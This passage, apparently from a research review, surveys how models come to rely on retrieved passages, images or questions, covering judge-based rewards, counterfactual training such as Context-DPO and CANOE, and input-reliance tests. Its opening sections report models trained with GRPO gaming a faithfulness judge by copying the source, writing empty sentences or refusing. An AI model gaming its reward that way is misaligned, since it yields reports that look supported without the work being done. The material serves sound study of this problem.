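In one human-labelled set of answers, 98.1% of copied sentences and 87.8% of original ones were supported. At those rates, raising the share of copied sentences from 20% to 80% would raise the reward from 0.90 to 0.96, even if the sentences the model writes itself did not improve.

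Training Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on this reward produced the following results on one set of questions. An empty sentence here is one that the judge accepts based on the question alone, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song.

| Training | Reward | Words copied | Average length | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 words | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
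| Support reward | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 words | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| With a penalty for leaving the reference model | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 words | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 words | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |

Each penalty stopped the copying but led to shorter, emptier answers and more refusals. Roit and colleagues' penalty also shortened their summaries, though this improved the human ratings.

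Copying from the source and writing empty sentences are different failures. A copied sentence would have high pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the source, so the model is still using its input even if it isn't summarizing. An empty sentence could be written without the source, which makes it the response-only shortcut that this approach was supposed to exclude.

Pham and colleagues' remedy is to credit sentences individually. A sentence earns credit only if the passages support it, the question alone does not, and fewer than half of its words are in copied runs of five or more words. Training compares each sentence with all the others sampled for the same question, so a copied sentence gains nothing from being in a good answer.

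Across five sets of questions, the share of Qwen3.5-9B's original sentences that lacked support fell from 4.7% to 2.9%, while the number of supported original sentences rose from 2.2 to 3.0 per answer. The share of copied words fell from 28% to 22%. Two language models rated its whole answers about equal to the untuned model's. The method has weaknesses: it counts a close paraphrase as original, and the tuned model refuses less often even when the passages don't contain the answer. It would also need adjusting for summaries, because its test for emptiness relies on a question, which summaries don't have.

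### Errors in the judge

The judge accepted 94.7% of summaries from Roit and colleagues' best model, but human raters found only 56.6% supported. By majority vote, raters found something unsupported in 39 of the 100 summaries in the human test. Of these, 28 had a small addition, usually a name, number, place or role, and the judge had accepted most of them. One article mentioned a man called Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary correctly described him as an ambassador. Roit and colleagues suspect that the judge had also learned this in training. A judge that relies on memorized facts can therefore reward a model for adding details that are missing from the source, which the judge is meant to discourage.

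Other judges have different faults. Cao and Wang found that FactCC, an entailment-based score, had almost no correlation on XSum (−0.02) with the share of a summary's words that people had marked as errors. When they used FactCC to choose among candidate summaries, it sometimes picked ones with peculiar wording. People still rated the chosen summaries more factual than the usual ones in 23.7% of XSum cases and less factual in 4.7%, so even a weak judge can help choose among a few reasonable candidates. Reinforcement learning is riskier because it can train the model to exploit the judge's errors.

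Combining judges helps with errors they don't share. Ye and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on the two best beam-search results and got an AlignScore of 85.0 with the similarity metric alone, 86.5 with the entailment metric alone and 88.7 when both had to agree. But AlignScore is also an automatic judge and may miss some of the same errors. Pham and colleagues therefore also asked people to check sentences from Llama-3.1-8B's answers to 250 questions, and found 33.2% unsupported before training and 24.8% after.

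## The view that models should train on documents that contradict their memory

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system finds passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. This lets a developer supply recent or private information without retraining the model, as long as the model uses the passages. Often the model could also answer from memory, meaning what it learned in earlier training.

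When a passage agrees with a model's memory, a correct answer could have come from either. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue in *Faithfulness-QA* that only a passage that contradicts memory can show whether the model used the passage or its memory happened to match. Yu and colleagues, who proposed the decoding method FIDES, test with altered passages for a similar reason. In an ordinary test, a wrong answer may mean that the search failed or that the model ignored what the search found.

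The PMI between passage and answer shows why this also matters in training. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.98 as the capital of France before reading anything. A passage that says Paris can raise this to at most 1, a PMI of 0.02. If the passage instead says Lyon, which had a probability of 0.001 from memory, and the model then gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.9, the PMI is 6.8. The model can reach nearly the lowest possible loss on the first passage without reading it, but not on the second.

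Supporters of this view therefore change facts in the training passages and treat the passage's version as the correct answer.

### Where the altered passages come from

Longpre and others described the usual procedure in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021). They took questions whose answer is a named person, organization, place, date or number, and replaced every mention of that answer in the passage with a substitute. NQ-Swap, the dataset on which context-aware decoding made large gains, comes from this work.

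*DisentQA* (2022) trained models on altered passages to give two answers, one from the passage and one from memory. With no passage, one version's memory answers were correct about 31% of the time, compared with 28% for a model trained only to answer from memory. But the memory answers still changed when the passage did, so the separation was incomplete.

Ju and colleagues automated the substitution and produced 99,094 altered examples from about 175,000 questions. All 200 examples they sampled passed their checks, but the checks covered only mechanical points, such as whether the new name had replaced the old one. One altered passage gives the actor David Soul's birthplace as "Amritsar, Illinois". If many passages contain oddities like this, a model could learn to follow a passage only when it looks edited.

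### How Context-DPO builds its pairs

Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, used altered passages for preference tuning. They also created ConFiQA, a set of 18,000 questions that supplies both the training pairs and a test. They build each example as follows:

1. Take a fact from Wikidata, a public database, such as that the footballer Bobby Moore was a citizen of the United Kingdom. The facts concern the subjects of popular Wikipedia pages, so models are likely to remember them.
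2. Replace the last part of the fact with something of the same kind, here the United States.
3. Have GPT-4 write a true description of Moore that includes the original fact, then swap in the new country wherever the old one appears, including under other names. Starting with a true description avoids the risk that GPT-4 will ignore or contradict a false fact.
4. Write two answers from the same sentence templates. The chosen answer follows the altered fact and the rejected answer follows the original.
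5. Train the model on these pairs with ordinary DPO.

A third of the questions need one fact. The rest need a chain of two to four facts, with one or all of them altered. For instance, one question asks for the head of state of the country where Moore is a citizen. The altered passages make Moore American and name Željko Komšić as president of the United States. The chosen answer ends with Komšić and the rejected answer with Charles III.

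The table shows how often models gave the passage's answer, averaged over the three parts of ConFiQA. The prompting method presents the passage as someone's opinion and tells the model to answer accordingly.

| Model | Before | Prompting | Supervised training | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 48.6% | 60.0% | 49.7% | 66.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.4% | 23.2% | 31.0% | 57.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.0% | 40.0% | 25.1% | 58.0% |
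| Qwen2-7B | 18.6% | 44.1% | 19.4% | 63.5% |

Bi and colleagues report these gains as 35% to 280%. The upper figure, for Qwen2, is an average of relative gains. Qwen2 started at only 10.0% on the part with every fact altered. Its average rose by 45 percentage points, which is still a large effect.

The gains carried over to other questions. On altered passages from Natural Questions, Llama-3-8B gave the passage's answer 60.7% of the time before tuning and 98.4% after. Tuning also raised its accuracy at following new facts stated as instructions from 56.8% to 71.3%, measured with one worked example in the prompt.

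Supervised training on the chosen answers hardly helped, and Bi and colleagues take this as evidence that the model needs the comparison with a rejected answer. But in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had more success with supervised training on their own data, half of it altered. This training raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on ConFiQA from 58.2% to 70.3%, close to the 72.9% they measured for Context-DPO.

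### Whether the pairs teach reading

Because the answers share templates, their length and style give little indication of which is better. However, every chosen answer follows an altered fact and every rejected answer follows the original, so a response-only reward that favours statements contradicting the model's memory would also rank the pairs correctly. As with the two bears, adding mirrored pairs would rule out this reward. These would use the original passage, with the true answer chosen. Bi and colleagues' pairs use only the altered passages.

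Si and colleagues' results count against the simplest version of this worry, that training teaches a general preference for false answers. They tested Context-DPO on FiQA, which combines ConFiQA's questions with the original, true passages. Such a preference should have lowered accuracy there, but accuracy was nearly unchanged for Llama-3-8B (59.3% before training and 59.5% after) and rose from 68.4% to 78.2% for Qwen2.5-7B.

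Bi and colleagues checked for damage to general ability using TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, without any passage. On the strictest measure, the four models' scores changed by between −2.0 and +0.6 points. They conclude that the tuning does no harm, but this test provides little evidence about writing, reasoning or the use of ordinary search results. They acknowledge that they have not tested the method extensively in typical RAG systems.

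### Why reliance on passages can fall during training

Ordinary instruction data often include passages too, but Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that instruction tuning teaches models to use them only at first.

They tuned three models with about 7 billion parameters on three general instruction sets and tested them repeatedly during tuning. The tests used altered biographies of real people, passages about invented world events, and the altered sayings from MemoTrap. When they tuned Llama-2-7B on the TULU set, the share of answers that followed the prompt rose from 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. Scores on ordinary tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading kept improving. Reliance on the prompt often peaked before the model had gone through the training data once, so ordinary overfitting is an unlikely cause.

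Goyal and colleagues ruled out two other explanations. They removed every training example that mentioned a country or capital, but the model's reliance on its input still fell on a test about altered capitals, so the model was not just memorizing competing facts. Reliance also fell when they trained only on examples that came with an input text, so examples without one were not the only cause.

The deciding factor was whether the model could answer without the passage. A passage saying that Einstein played the violin is largely redundant because the model has probably learned this already, but the same statement about an unknown person called Emmy is essential. Goyal and colleagues measured how well the model could predict each answer without its passage, then removed the 25% of examples it predicted best, after which the model's reliance on the passages barely fell.

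Their explanation is that different examples dominate the gradient as training proceeds. Early on, the model has a high loss on answers it can't know without the passage, so these examples push it to attend to the passage. Their influence shrinks as the model learns to answer them. Redundant examples, whose passages repeat facts the model already knows, then have more effect, and the model can improve on those by attending to a familiar name and recalling the fact. Training can also store new facts in memory, which makes more passages redundant. Goyal and colleagues prove that in a one-layer model, under simplifying assumptions, attention shifts towards the passage and then back. In Llama-2-7B, average attention to the passage also rose and fell, though they don't claim that this caused the change in answers.

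### Remedies and their costs

Removing redundant examples helps, but it requires data in which the passage is separate from the rest of the prompt, and scores on ordinary tests were lower. Goyal and colleagues also tried adding altered passages. When these equaled 10% of the Alpaca instruction set in size, the model followed altered biographies more often but did no better on the altered sayings.

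Accuracy on SQuAD, a reading test with ordinary passages, fell from 76% to 62%. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the altered examples discouraged answers that agree with known facts. ConFiQA's pairs carry the same risk, although here the problem arose in supervised training. Adding altered passages equal to only 1% of TULU made little difference to reliance or SQuAD accuracy.

Another remedy was to update only the parts of the model that determine where attention goes. This made the model rely more on the passages in the test about invented events, but not in the other two tests, and it could lower ordinary scores.

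*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that examples whose answers depend on supplied text were rare in three instruction datasets. Adding a marker to those examples during training, and to prompts afterwards, made models use the supplied text more. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) found that training only on such examples made the chatbot Vicuna-7B more faithful to its input but lowered its instruction-following scores by 37.9%. Shorter answers explained only part of the drop.

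### Direct tests of preference tuning

Goyal and colleagues studied only supervised tuning, so their experiments don't show whether preference tuning has the same effect. The same mechanism could apply, because when the passage and memory both support the chosen answer, DPO can widen its margin over the rejected answer by relying on either one. But this is an argument by analogy, and direct tests have had mixed results.

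*Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein, 2026) tracks models through supervised tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. On two sets of altered passages, Llama-3.2-1B gave the passage's answer about 80% to 90% of the time throughout supervised tuning and DPO, with no sharp fall like the one in Llama-2-7B.

Training changed the kind of passage the models followed. Supervised tuning made them favour short, fluent passages that shared words with the question. DPO reversed this in the 1-billion-parameter model but strengthened the preference for shared words in an 8-billion-parameter model. In both models' preference data, chosen answers shared more words with the question than rejected ones did, but the gap was 0.031 for the larger model and 0.008 for the smaller one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Wangsajaya and colleagues attribute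 DPO's different effects to the data, but there were only two sets of preference data, so other differences between the models could be responsible.

In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared base models with their released instruction-tuned versions. The base models followed a one-sentence false statement 65% to 87% of the time, while the tuned versions did so 22% to 37% of the time. Developers usually combine several kinds of training in such releases, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

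The closest comparison comes from Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in nine ways and tested them on CounterFact, using only questions the original model could answer from memory. The table shows the share of answers that matched the passage, counting only those that matched either the passage or memory.

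| Training | Passages used | Followed the passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.8% |
| GRPO, rewarded for correct answers | Ordinary | 56.9% |
| GRPO, with a PMI reward added | Ordinary | 57.7% |
| GRPO, rewarded for the passage's answer | Altered | 56.6% |
| Supervised | Ordinary | 58.3% |
| Supervised | Mostly altered | 62.0% |
| DPO | Altered (ConFiQA) | 64.6% |

DPO did best here, but its gain was much larger on ConFiQA, the source of its training pairs, where the rate rose from 58.6% to 96.4%. The four other models that Gupta and Gupta tuned with DPO also ended above 94% on ConFiQA. The recipes also differed in the amount of data and training, so the table doesn't show that DPO is inherently better. DPO lowered some models' scores on HotpotQA, which asks questions that require several ordinary passages. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's score didn't change, but a 3-billion-parameter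 Qwen model fell from 56.6 to 53.6, and a Llama model lost 9.5 points.

Before any training, Gupta and Gupta also calculated the average difference between the model's internal activity when it followed the passage and when it followed memory. Adding this difference to the untuned model's activity produced 35% of DPO's gain, and subtracting it from the DPO-tuned model's activity removed most of the gain. DPO therefore seems mainly to have strengthened an ability the model already had.

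Preference tuning can also shift reliance towards one source without teaching the model to weigh sources. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026), a vision-language model given a picture and text that contradicted each other mostly followed whichever came second. DPO on 1,834 pairs made from NQ-Swap slightly weakened this tendency when the picture came second but strengthened it when the text came second.

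### Reinforcement learning on altered passages

Si and colleagues had much more success with reinforcement learning than Gupta and Gupta did. Their method, CANOE, uses 10,000 questions and passages that GPT-4o wrote from Wikidata facts. Half the passages are true, including some that require several steps of reasoning or mix in irrelevant material. The other half have the same forms but contain altered facts. Because the correct answer always comes from the passage, a model would fail on the true passages if it favoured false answers, and on the altered ones if it answered from memory.

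The model writes its reasoning, then a long answer, then a short one. It earns one point if the short answer exactly matches the passage's answer and another for using the right format. To score the long answer, a program replaces the passage with it and asks the model the question again. If the model can still find the correct short answer, the long answer earns a point.

This third reward prevents a failure that Si and colleagues saw with ordinary GRPO, where the model learned to copy fragments of the passage even when the user wanted a summary or explanation. GPT-4o rated the quality of that model's long answers at 23.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 79.7 for the model trained with the full method.

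The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B. FaithEval is a multiple-choice test with altered passages, and FollowRAG uses real search results, which may not contain the answer. The last column shows the percentage of XSum summaries in which an automatic checker found no unsupported statement.

| Training | ConFiQA | FiQA (true passages) | FaithEval | FollowRAG | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
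| None | 58.2 | 59.3 | 52.0 | 44.8 | 64.2 |
| Supervised | 70.3 | 59.9 | 43.0 | 21.0 | 62.2 |
| Context-DPO | 72.9 | 59.5 | 37.5 | 43.8 | 65.2 |
| CANOE | 80.9 | 84.9 | 74.6 | 51.7 | 74.4 |

CANOE improved on every test, while Context-DPO lost 14.5 points on FaithEval. Gupta and Gupta report that DPO improved their models' FaithEval scores, so this loss may depend on the model or the details of training. Si and colleagues' headline gain of 22.6 points overstates CANOE's improvement a little, because the question-answering tests were scored by exact match and CANOE trains the model to give short answers. If any response containing the right answer is counted as correct, the average gain is 16.2 points.

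One of their experiments tested the central claim of this view by replacing the altered passages with the same number of true ones and repeating the training. Average accuracy on the short-answer tests was 67.8%, compared with 73.1% for the full method and 51.9% for the untuned model. Contradiction helped, but true passages alone produced three quarters of the gain, even though several of the tests used altered passages.

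### Why reinforcement learning results differ

GRPO can strengthen a behaviour only if at least one of the answers it samples for a question shows it. If the model follows the passage with probability $p$, a group of eight answers includes at least one that does so with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^8$$

This is 34% when $p$ is 0.05 but only 0.8% when $p$ is 0.001.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues studied this limit in a text game in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026). They trained small language models on 9 million games in which a key usually opens a chest. Sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works, so the player should switch tools after enough failures. When the switch appeared in one of every 23 relevant decisions in the training games, reinforcement learning usually strengthened it, at least with small groups of attempts. When it appeared in one in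 232 or fewer, the models did not learn to switch in any of 90 runs and became even less likely to try it.

Across 400 runs, a run had an even chance of learning the switch when about 35 groups were expected to contain a successful attempt. If the same threshold applied to following a passage, training would need about 100 groups at a $p$ of 0.05 and 4,400 at 0.001. These figures are only illustrative, because the threshold changed with the training recipe. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that none had learned before.

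This may partly explain CANOE's success, since Llama-3-8B already gave the passage's answer to more than half of the ConFiQA questions. It explains Gupta and Gupta's weak results less well. They used supervised training to make the passage's answer more common among the model's attempts, but GRPO then added only 0.1 percentage points. Their runs lasted 200 steps and lacked CANOE's mix of tasks and rewards, and either difference could have affected the result.

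### Teaching a model to trust any passage

The main objection to training on invented facts is that a model could learn to repeat a forged or outdated page, since neither Context-DPO nor CANOE rewards it for rejecting a false passage. The gains on ConFiQA do not answer this objection, because the test counts repeating a false passage as correct.

*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) supports part of the objection. The researchers tuned Qwen3 models on questions with different numbers of relevant documents. Training with more relevant documents improved accuracy when the test documents supported the right answer, but lowered it when they supported a wrong answer or when the test included no documents. The experiment varied the relevance of the training documents, not whether they contradicted memory, so a model can become too dependent on documents even without training on invented facts.

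Si and colleagues found no such loss. When they removed the passages from FaithEval and asked for the true answers, CANOE's models did about as well as the untuned ones. This shows that the models kept their knowledge, but not that they would rely on it when given a false passage.

A developer can also mix irrelevant passages with the altered ones, which trains the model to ignore irrelevant text as well. One of Gupta and Gupta's supervised recipes did this, following an earlier method called KAFT. It scored 60.2% on CounterFact, only slightly below the 62.0% for the recipe with mostly altered passages.

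Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' game suggests another option, which is to reward the model for being right about the world instead of agreeing with the latest evidence. If a lock has changed in a fraction $\nu$ of games and a working lock resists the key 20% of the time, the probability that it has changed after $k$ failures is

$$\frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}$$

With $\nu$ at 0.05, this probability is 21% after one failure and 57% after two, and switching is the better choice above about 44%. Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two, close to these probabilities. After it, they chose the hammer 10% and 77% of the time, so they had become more cautious about weak evidence and more willing to act on strong evidence. Applying this training to documents would require questions with known true answers and passages of varying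 reliability.

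## How can one tell whether a model uses its input?

The rival diagnoses come from different tests, though all three studies concluded that the input mattered little. Wang and colleagues trained a model without images, which measured what training had taught the model. Mao and colleagues gave a reward model the wrong prompts, which measured what its score depends on. Ko and colleagues compared preferences with and without a caption, which measured how far tuning had changed that dependence. A model can rely on its input by one of these measures and not by another.

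The tests in use fall into five groups.

| Test | What researchers do | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Training without the input | Remove the input from the training examples, then test with it | How much of the gain from training required the input |
| Deleting or swapping the input | Keep the answer and rescore it with the input missing or mismatched | How much a score or probability depends on the input |
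| Editing the input | Change the fact that decides the answer, then ask again | Whether the answer follows that fact |
| Withholding the input at test time | Ask the test questions without the input | How many of the questions a model can answer anyway |
| Attribution | Remove or alter one part of the input at a time | Which parts affect the answer |

### Training without the input

Let $a_0$ be a model's accuracy before training, $a_{\text{real}}$ its accuracy after ordinary training, and $a_{\text{blind}}$ its accuracy after training without the input. All three tests include the input. The share of the gain that did not require the input in training is

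$$\frac{a_{\text{blind}} - a_0}{a_{\text{real}} - a_0}$$

In Wang and colleagues' experiment on images, this share was about 1, although the whole gain was too small to give a precise ratio.

A larger experiment shows that this test is easy to misread. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model on geometry problems, using GRPO instead of preference pairs. They repeated the training with captions, no image, or a plain gray image in place of the diagrams, then tested every version with and without the diagrams. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

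| Training | Tested with diagrams | Tested with gray images | Tested with no image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real diagrams | +23.8 | +1.9 | +3.6 |
| Captions | +17.1 | +2.4 | +3.7 |
| No image | +13.7 | +1.5 | +4.4 |
| Gray images | +12.5 | +1.4 | +3.2 |

Training without diagrams produced more than half of the gain, but that gain nearly disappeared when the diagrams were missing from the test. The model had learned something from text that helped it answer questions about diagrams it could already read. Better-formatted answers do not explain this, because training without diagrams produced about the same share of the gain on questions where the original model had already given a readable answer. For a 7-billion-parameter model, training with gray images produced 78% of the gain. A high share therefore shows that training taught the model little about using the images, but it does not show that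 the trained model ignores them.

The same test can also show that a gain depends on the images. Ye, Jiang and colleagues drew plots of labelled points and asked questions such as "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" Training the 7-billion-parameter model on these plots raised its accuracy on new, denser ones from 42.5% to 74.0% in 30 steps, and to 87.5% in 100. Thirty steps with gray images instead produced almost none of this gain. The training method and the reward for correct, properly formatted answers were the same as before, so the choice of questions made the difference. This favours the view that the data are at fault, although preference tuning might behave differently.

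### Deleting or swapping the input

Researchers can also leave training alone and rescore a finished answer. If $x'$ is an empty input or one taken from another example, they can measure the change in the answer's score or the change in the margin between two answers:

$$r(x,y) - r(x',y) \qquad \text{or} \qquad m(x) - m(x')$$

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, ran such tests on four reward models for mathematics. These models learn from solutions labelled right or wrong rather than from preference pairs, and they estimate the probability that a solution is correct. Three score each step of a solution, and for these the researchers used the score of the last step. The fourth scores only the whole solution.

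The researchers sampled 32 solutions to each problem. They then deleted the question, swapped it for another, or replaced its numbers with random ones, and measured the absolute change in each solution's score, $|r(x,y) - r(x',y)|$. For the smallest reward model, deleting the question changed the scores least and replacing its numbers changed them most, especially on school word problems. Deleting the question also changed the ranking of the solutions less than swapping it did.

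They then used the reward models to pick the best of several attempts. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four sets.

| Reward model | Single attempt | Best, with question | Best, question deleted | Best, question swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B (16 attempts) | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B (16 attempts) | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 8B, whole solution (8 attempts) | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
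| Llama 8B, step by step (8 attempts) | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Deleting the question reduced the gain from the smaller Skywork model only slightly, from 2.1 points to 1.7. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly judge whether a solution is consistent, and that understanding the question matters less than people assume.

Deleting the question, as the only test, would have understated how much both Llama models use it. When given the wrong question instead, both models picked solutions slightly worse than a single attempt. A model that ignored the question would have picked the same solutions in every condition.

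The likely reason is that a worked solution repeats much of the problem. "The train covers 60 km in 2 hours, so its speed is 30 km/h" contains the facts from the question, so deleting the question removes little information. But a swapped question contradicts the solution. Such mismatches may be rare in a reward model's training data, so part of the fall could come from the input being unusual.

The large effect of changing the numbers is also hard to interpret, because Xu and colleagues measured only the change in absolute scores. The scores clearly depend on the numbers, but the preference between two solutions may not. Suppose two solutions score 0.9 and 0.6 with the true question, and 0.5 and 0.2 after the numbers change. Both scores fall by 0.4, so the gap stays at 0.3 and the reward model still ranks the same solution first. This could easily happen, because both solutions use the original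 numbers and conflict with the new question in the same way. Best-of-several selection and the Bradley-Terry loss use only the gap between scores.

### Preference gain and hallucination

Contextual preference gain, the change in margin when a caption is added, avoids the problem with absolute scores. Ko and colleagues plotted it against hallucination rates for several models and reported a strong negative correlation on Object HalBench and AMBER, though they gave no coefficient. The average gain also rose steadily as they added more sentences from an accurate caption, which suggests that the gain tracks how much useful information the input contains.

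The correlation doesn't show whether a low gain causes hallucination. A model whose margins are all twice as large also has twice the gain, even if the caption contributes the same fraction of each margin. Generally more effective training could therefore raise the gain and reduce hallucination without the higher gain causing the reduction.

Two other results from the same experiments weaken the case that raising the gain reduces hallucination. During ordinary DPO with captions, the gain stayed near or below zero, yet this training accounted for most of the fall in hallucination. When Ko and colleagues added only the loss term that raises the gain, hallucination did not improve. On Object HalBench, the share of responses with invented objects stayed at 5.9% for LLaVA and rose from 2.5% to 3.5% for Qwen2-VL. The share fell for both models only when the loss also trained them to keep the right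 preference without the caption. Without that extra training, the gain can rise just because preferences without the caption get worse, so a higher gain does not necessarily mean that the model uses its input better.

### Editing the fact that decides the answer

A stricter test changes the input so that the correct answer changes, for example by turning a brown bear white. In *VisualFLIP*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 687 such pairs of images and tested 24 models on them, asking the same question about both images in a pair. Most pairs are computer-drawn puzzles, and 172 are edited images from a mathematics test.

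They report two measures. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model answers both images correctly. A model that always gives the same answer to a question, whatever the image, scores zero. The collapse rate looks only at pairs where the model got at least one image right:

$$\text{collapse rate} = \frac{\text{pairs with at least one right answer and the same answer twice}}{\text{pairs with at least one right answer}}$$

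Ordinary error rates may not distinguish a model that does not use the changed fact from one that misreads it. Suppose two models answer a question about the bear's colour for 100 pairs of pictures, each pair containing an original and an edited version.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with both answers right | 80 | 80 |
| Pairs with the same answer twice, right for the original | 20 | 0 |
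| Pairs with two different answers, one of them wrong | 0 | 20 |
| Hallucinated colours, out of 200 answers | 20 (10%) | 20 (10%) |
| Pairs in which the answer changed | 80 | 100 |
| Collapse rate | 20% | 0% |

The two models hallucinate equally often and have the same pair accuracy. But in 20 pairs, Model A answers "brown" regardless of the picture, while Model B changes its answer when the picture is edited but gets a colour wrong, perhaps by calling a white bear grey. If tested only on the original pictures, Model A would make no mistakes and could appear to be better at reading pictures.

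In *VisualFLIP*, MiMo-v2.5 and Grok 4.3 solved similar shares of the pairs (51.0% and 52.5%), but Grok 4.3's collapse rate was nearly twice as high (18.4% compared with 9.6%). GPT-5.5, one of the strongest models, solved 78.6% with a collapse rate of 5.8%. The benchmark also includes five models that other teams trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using reinforcement learning, to zoom in on images or otherwise work with them. Their collapse rates ranged from 42.6% to 53.0%, compared with 53.0% for the original, so the extra training did little to make answers depend on the picture.

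Familiar facts can be especially hard to override. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, a 2026 study, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model counted features such as an animal's legs. It answered correctly for 138 of 197 normal pictures. After an edit changed the number, it kept its original answer for 131 of those 138.

Such tests need a control, because an unstable model may change its answer after any edit. Zhu and colleagues therefore made edits of the same size to irrelevant parts of the picture. Qwen3.6-Plus changed its answer after 96% of the relevant edits and 2% of the irrelevant ones. For GPT-5-mini the figures were 81% and 40%, so many of its changed answers may have had nothing to do with the evidence. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) builds a control into the measure itself:

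$$R = P(\text{wrong after a misleading edit}) - P(\text{wrong after a matched harmless edit})$$

If a model is wrong 30% of the time after misleading edits and 10% of the time after harmless ones, its reliance on the edited cue is the difference, 0.20. A high value can be bad, since the cue may be a misleading label added to the picture.

The edits can be faulty. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) reports that 87.9% of automatic edits were correct and accurately described when checked. If an edit leaves the original answer true, a model that reads the picture perfectly will appear to have ignored the change. Results also depend on how the questions are asked. When Zhu and colleagues showed both pictures in one conversation instead of two, Qwen3.6-Plus repeated its first answer much more often, and its pair accuracy fell from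 80.2% to 49.3%.

Removing the whole picture can make a model appear more dependent on it than editing the picture does. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) found that seven open models fell to near chance on three benchmarks without their pictures, which suggests heavy reliance. The researchers then replaced the object in question with an unrelated one. Six models still answered that the original object was present in 27% to 63% of cases. These models needed a picture, but often seemed to guess from the rest of the scene whether the object was there.

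### Withholding the input from a test

A developer can also run an existing benchmark without its images and compare the scores. Dividing the accuracy without images by the accuracy with them gives the share that the model retains, but this gives credit for lucky guesses. Ye, Jiang and colleagues correct for chance:

$$\rho = \frac{a_{\text{without}} - c}{a_{\text{with}} - c}$$

where $c$ is the accuracy expected from guessing. For their 3-billion-parameter model, the uncorrected share was 0.83 on BLINK, a test of visual perception, and 0.85 on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a mathematics test with diagrams. After the correction the shares were 0.27 and 0.66, so the two benchmarks were much less alike than they had seemed.

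*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks of images and videos. Without any images, the models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy, though these figures are not corrected for chance. On MMMU-Pro, which has university-level questions with four options each, GPT-5.1 scored 47.9% without images and 76.0% with them. It therefore kept 63% of its accuracy, or 45% after subtracting the 25% expected by chance from both scores.

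The same team trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On a hidden test set, it beat much larger models that were given the X-rays, and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of the questions and options must therefore have given away many answers. The result is little evidence of whether the other models used the X-rays, since a model can use an X-ray even when it could have guessed the answer without it.

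On newer benchmarks, by contrast, models score very low without the visual input. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) has 522 open-ended questions about what pictures and videos imply, such as whether a car would fit between two others. The best of 25 models, GPT-6-astra, scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them. Without them, it answered only four questions correctly in all three attempts. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models also fell to roughly 1% to 9% without the image on questions written to require it.

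The questions changed along with the models, so these results don't show that recent models rely more on images than the four in *Mirage* did. Open-ended questions have no options to eliminate, and both newer benchmarks were designed to exclude questions that wording alone could answer. A model's score with the input withheld therefore depends at least as much on the benchmark as on the model.

The instructions also affect the result. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it scored lower on all three benchmarks they tried than when they left the image out without saying so. Without such a warning, models often described images that did not exist. Benchmark designers who ask a model to guess may therefore miss questions that it can answer from the text.

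Missing answers can distort the comparison in the opposite direction. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), GPT-5.5 had a tight limit on output length and returned nothing for 78.9% of questions without images and 38.4% of questions with them. Counting the empty responses as wrong would make the model look highly dependent on images. Excluding them left only 805 of 4,751 questions to compare, and these were unlikely to be typical.

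One remedy is to remove every question that any of the models can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues did this for three benchmarks and removed about three quarters of the questions. On the remaining questions in MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The filter keeps only questions that all the models got wrong without images, so it also favours questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer. Scores on the filtered benchmarks are therefore useful for comparing those models with one another, but not for measuring how well they interpret images.

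### Questions whose wording suggests the wrong answer

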